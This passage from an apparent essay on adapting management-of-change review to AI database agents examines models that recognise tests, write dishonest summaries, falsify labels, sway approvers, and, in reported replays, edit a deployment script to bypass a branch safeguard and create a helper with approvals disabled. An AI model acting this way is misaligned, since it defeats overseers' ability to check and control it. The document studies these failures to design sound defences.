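The company can at least calculate how often reviews must prevent a loss to cover their cost. If a full review takes 10 hours at $100 an hour, it costs $1,000. Reviewing changes that could each cause a $50,000 loss then pays for itself if it prevents one such loss in every 50 requests. This calculation leaves out the cost of delay and the benefit of preventing harm to customers that the company does not pay for.

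The database company can also measure how well it follows its own procedure. After the Geismar explosion, the CSB recommended that Williams track whether it had done an MOC review for every change that needed one, and how good and complete the reviews were (*Status Change Summary*). OSHA requires an audit at least every three years, but software changes much faster than a chemical plant, so the database company could check every month. Its systems already log changes to logins, instructions and tools, and it could pick 60 of these changes at random and look for the matching approvals. If none is missing, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5 percent on the share of changes that were unapproved. This works only if the logs are complete.

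For each approved change, the company should also record what the reviewers expected and what happened. If they predicted no lock longer than two seconds and the agent caused six such locks in a month, reviewers should start from that result when they consider the next request. The company should record rejected requests too. Lonkar recommends distinguishing changes that failed a test from those with too little evidence to decide, because the second kind may only need more testing.

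The company could test how well its reviewers catch faults by mixing invented requests with known faults among the real ones, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its experiment on approval. The reviewers would know that this happens but not which requests are invented, and the system would prevent those requests from taking effect. If the reviewers catch 16 of 20, the true rate is probably between about 56 and 94 percent. The range is wide, but the test directly measures how often review stops bad changes, and accident statistics leave out the changes it stops.

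## When the agent can influence its own review

An AI agent may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and companies increasingly let agents write the code, analyses and reports that reviewers read. Engineers designed most of the procedures described so far for equipment that can do neither, such as relief valves.

### Models that recognize tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the output seemed meant for a user or a grader. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the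 newest model from each of three leading developers did better than its predecessors.

Some of this skill may come from noticing the format. In *EvalDetectBench*, short chats make up a larger share of the tests than of the real sessions. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, still found signs of recognition in control experiments with rewritten text, so surface wording is probably not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also asked the models outright whether they were being tested, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while working.

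Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models mention being tested, it has little effect on what they do, but a newer model may be different. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum writer peralice describes giving two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's use of the shortcut from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the result fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that announcing a gate changes how often the gate stops an agent.

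Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. An approver would need both estimates to judge how far to trust the results.

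A model that recognizes a test can look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which AISI simulated a difficult hacking exercise where internet access had apparently been left on by accident, much as in AISI's own July exercise. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so AISI can't yet tell whether the model would attack real systems.

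Some evaluators now decline to draw conclusions from such tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 41.1 percent of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. Partly because of this, and partly because it had only three days, Apollo did not treat Astra's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one group of tests because the model so often recognized them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

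### Discounting a clean record

Suppose the database agent completes 1,500 test runs without doing damage. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the chance of damage is 1 in 500. But if the agent recognized a share r of the runs as tests, and was careful only in those, they reveal nothing about how it behaves the rest of the time. The bound for real work is then

3 / (n × (1 − r)).

If r is 41 percent, as in Apollo's samples, only 885 runs count. The bound rises to 1 in 295, and the expected harm from a $50,000 accident rises to about $170 a run, above the company's $100 cap. If r is 90 percent, the bound is 1 in 50 and the expected harm is $1,000 a run.

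The company can't fix this by discarding the runs in which the agent mentions a test, because the remaining runs would still include some that the agent had recognized as tests without saying so. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 describes the model's awareness of tests as "significant, and not always verbalized".

A better approach would be to make the tests more like real work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. It kept each real conversation up to the final turn, then had Astra take over with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6 percent of these replays, far less often than in Apollo's invented scenarios but more than the 0.76 percent in the original sessions. OpenAI also showed another model pairs of real and replayed sessions and asked which was real. The model picked the replay 42.6 percent of the time, when 50 percent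 would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

In these replays, Astra's actions drew 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for its predecessor. The improvement was about the same when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test. This is reasonable evidence that Astra is better behaved, although the remaining tasks may include some that a model recognized as tests without saying so.

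The database company's plan to rerun 300 old migrations on restored copies of production resembles OpenAI's replay. Like OpenAI, the company could test whether a model can tell the reruns from real sessions, and rely less on them if it easily can. The migrations it deliberately interrupts are probably the easiest to recognize, because few real ones stop halfway.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also adjust its activity during tests. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then used this method to make it behave in tests as it did with real users. A company that rents a model cannot do this itself, but it could ask whether the provider has.

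### Evidence that the agent writes

The database agent already writes the migrations. The team might also have it write the tests, summarize the results and draft the safety argument. A reviewer who read only the summary would then rely on the agent's honesty about its own work.

Newer models seem to be much more honest than older ones. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's figures, reports that researchers asked models to summarize a coding session with failed tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2 percent of the time, and Fable 5 did so 4.6 percent of the time. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor did so in 36 of 100. But in response to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. peralice at first thought the grader's accusations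 of cheating were mistaken, but found that Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from those in its code.

Spot checks can catch frequent misreporting. If 4.6 percent of an agent's reports are false, a reviewer who checks 60 of them at random against the raw records has a 94 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.17 percent are false, as in Astra's labelling task, the chance falls to 10 percent, and the reviewer would have to check about 1,760 reports to raise it to 95 percent.

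For important decisions, reviewers should therefore start with evidence that the agent did not produce. The test system can record whether a migration passed, and a separate program can check the resulting tables against their expected contents. The agent's summary can still help reviewers decide where to look. If the company uses an AI model to check the work, the model should come from a different developer and receive the raw results. A second copy of the agent's model would probably miss the same faults, and any checker that saw only the summary would depend on the agent as METR's reviewers depended on Anthropic.

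The agent must also be unable to change the gate. In one of OpenAI's replays, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch. Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and then tried to use it. In MOC terms, Astra relaxed a constraint on itself, and nobody reviewed the change. In another replay, Astra set up a helper agent to run every hour, gave it more permissions than the job needed and turned off approval for its individual actions.

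Having the agent ask for permission is not enough either. In AISI's simulated exercise, Astra tried to ask the user before certain actions 81 percent of the time, but 27 percent of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. The database company should keep the policy, test results and approval records where the agent's login cannot change them, and accept an approval only from the approver's own account.

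### How far an AI could sway an approver

An accurate report can still persuade someone to make a bad decision. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. The AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

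The AI seems to have won through volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

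Suppose the head of operations approves a request when his confidence reaches 70 out of 100. A shift of 13 points, about what the AI achieved, would change his decision only if he started between 57 and 70. With a debater's shift of 8 points, he would have to start at 62 or above. On these figures, an AI could change borderline decisions but would rarely turn a firm refusal into an approval.

The survey participants are only loosely comparable to an approver, because they were paid to take part and would not have to answer for a damaged database. The AI's lead over humans was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less), so a specialist might be harder to persuade. Most of the effect wore off within 5 to 10 months, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that doesn't help if the approver signs the same day.

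The researchers also told the AI to persuade. An agent asked only to summarize test results may not try to, but the lead of the requesting team could ask it for the strongest case. The company can limit the effect by capping the argument at two pages and requiring each claim to link to a record. The approver should read the test results first and not discuss the request with the agent. Nobody has tested these rules on approvers, but they are meant to reduce the volume and speed that gave the AI its advantage. A short argument is also easier to review for someone already tired of approving requests.

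### Changing a constraint through training

An administrator can add one line to a permission list without changing the rest. But to relax a trained refusal, a developer usually has to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. This changes weights the model also uses for other tasks.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, showed how far the effects can spread. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. When the researchers reworded the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the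 side effect almost disappeared, even though the code was just as flawed. A reviewer who looked only at the code could not have predicted the difference.

Qi and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions could make models refuse fewer dangerous requests.

Large training runs have side effects too, though their causes are harder to trace. OpenAI found that Astra became better able to control its written reasoning as training went on, which makes that reasoning less useful for monitoring. OpenAI is fairly confident that it had not directly rewarded this ability. Li and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 percent of cases at first and 80 percent by the end of training. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 reports improvements over Sonnet 4.6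 on most measures of alignment, but the new model was slightly easier to misuse through harmful standing instructions.

For a permission list, a solver can find every request that the new version allows and the old version denied. No comparable tool exists for weights, so the developer has to test one behaviour at a time. By the rule of three, ruling out a harmful response rate above 1 percent takes 300 clean tests. Testing 50 behaviours this way would take 15,000 tests and would still miss changes in behaviours nobody had thought to test.

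The database company can avoid the problem by changing the agent's tools instead of retraining its model. If the model is reluctant to type commands that alter production, the company can give the agent a tool that takes the number of a tested migration and has a separate program run it. The change then stays in the harness, where reviewers can read it and an administrator can reverse it.

### The objection that industrial procedures assume a passive system

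Sceptics can use these findings to argue that MOC is the wrong template for AI agents. An agent might try to pass its own review, whereas a chemical plant can't. Engineers can calculate the thrust on a pipe, but nobody can calculate from a model's weights what it will do with a new permission. Plants also change slowly enough for a committee to keep up, whereas an agent can finish a migration in seconds and its developer may replace the model within a year. Carlucci and colleagues set HAZOP aside partly for this kind of reason, and they also questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is fast enough for an agent.

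One reply is that plants have never been passive, because the people in them can get around checks, as supervisors at Texas City and operators at Bayer did. Companies therefore separate duties so that whoever wants a change cannot also approve it.

Engineers have dealt with a machine that behaved differently when tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the gap by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. People had written the software deliberately, and investigators could eventually read it. Nobody can read a model's weights in the same way, but measuring behaviour in ordinary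 use works for both cars and models.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) address a different part of the objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that established safety methods still suit advanced AI, but that developers have borrowed the wrong part of them by relying on tests done just before release. In their view, aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the aircraft didn't crash when tested. This point matters more if models can recognize tests. But it is more useful for the harness than for the model, since developers understand how a login restricts an agent much better than how a training decision will affect its behaviour. Feakins and colleagues also warn against "paper safety", in which a safety argument is used merely to rubber-stamp a decision.

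The database company's strongest reply is that it can review constraints enforced outside the model much as it would review equipment. A read-only login blocks a write whether or not the agent treats the situation as a test. The permitted tables, the limit on locks and the undo mechanism also work without the agent's cooperation, as long as the agent can't edit them. Database engineers understand locks and backups well, so the company's knowledge of these controls is close to a plant engineer's knowledge of the plant's physics.

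These limits also reduce how much the company has to trust its tests. To keep expected harm within $100 a run when the worst loss is L dollars, it needs

n = 3L / (100 × (1 − r)) clean runs.

| Worst loss | Runs needed if the agent recognizes no tests | If it recognizes 41% | If it recognizes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1,500 | 2,542 | 15,000 |
| $10,000 | 300 | 508 | 3,000 |
| $1,000 | 30 | 51 | 300 |

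If the agent recognized every test, no number of runs would be enough. The company would then have to keep the worst loss at $100 or less, or have an engineer check each script.

Separation of duties works well for the people involved, and for the agent too if it cannot access the test system or the approval records. It fails if the company assigns the roles of author, tester and checker to three copies of one model, because all three have the same weights.

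The reply about speed applies to changes to the permission, which can wait for review however fast the agent works, but not to a migration that is already running. An engineer on duty can't react within seconds, so an automatic limit has to stop the damage.

None of the replies fully addresses the harm an agent can do within its permissions. A migration could run on a permitted table, at a permitted time, without holding a lock too long, and still put wrong values in a customer record. Login permissions can't prevent this because they don't check whether values are correct. The separate table comparison would catch the error if someone had specified what the table should contain, but for many migrations the agent is the most likely to write that specification. For any table where a wrong value would be seriously harmful, an engineer should write the specification before the agent writes the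 script.
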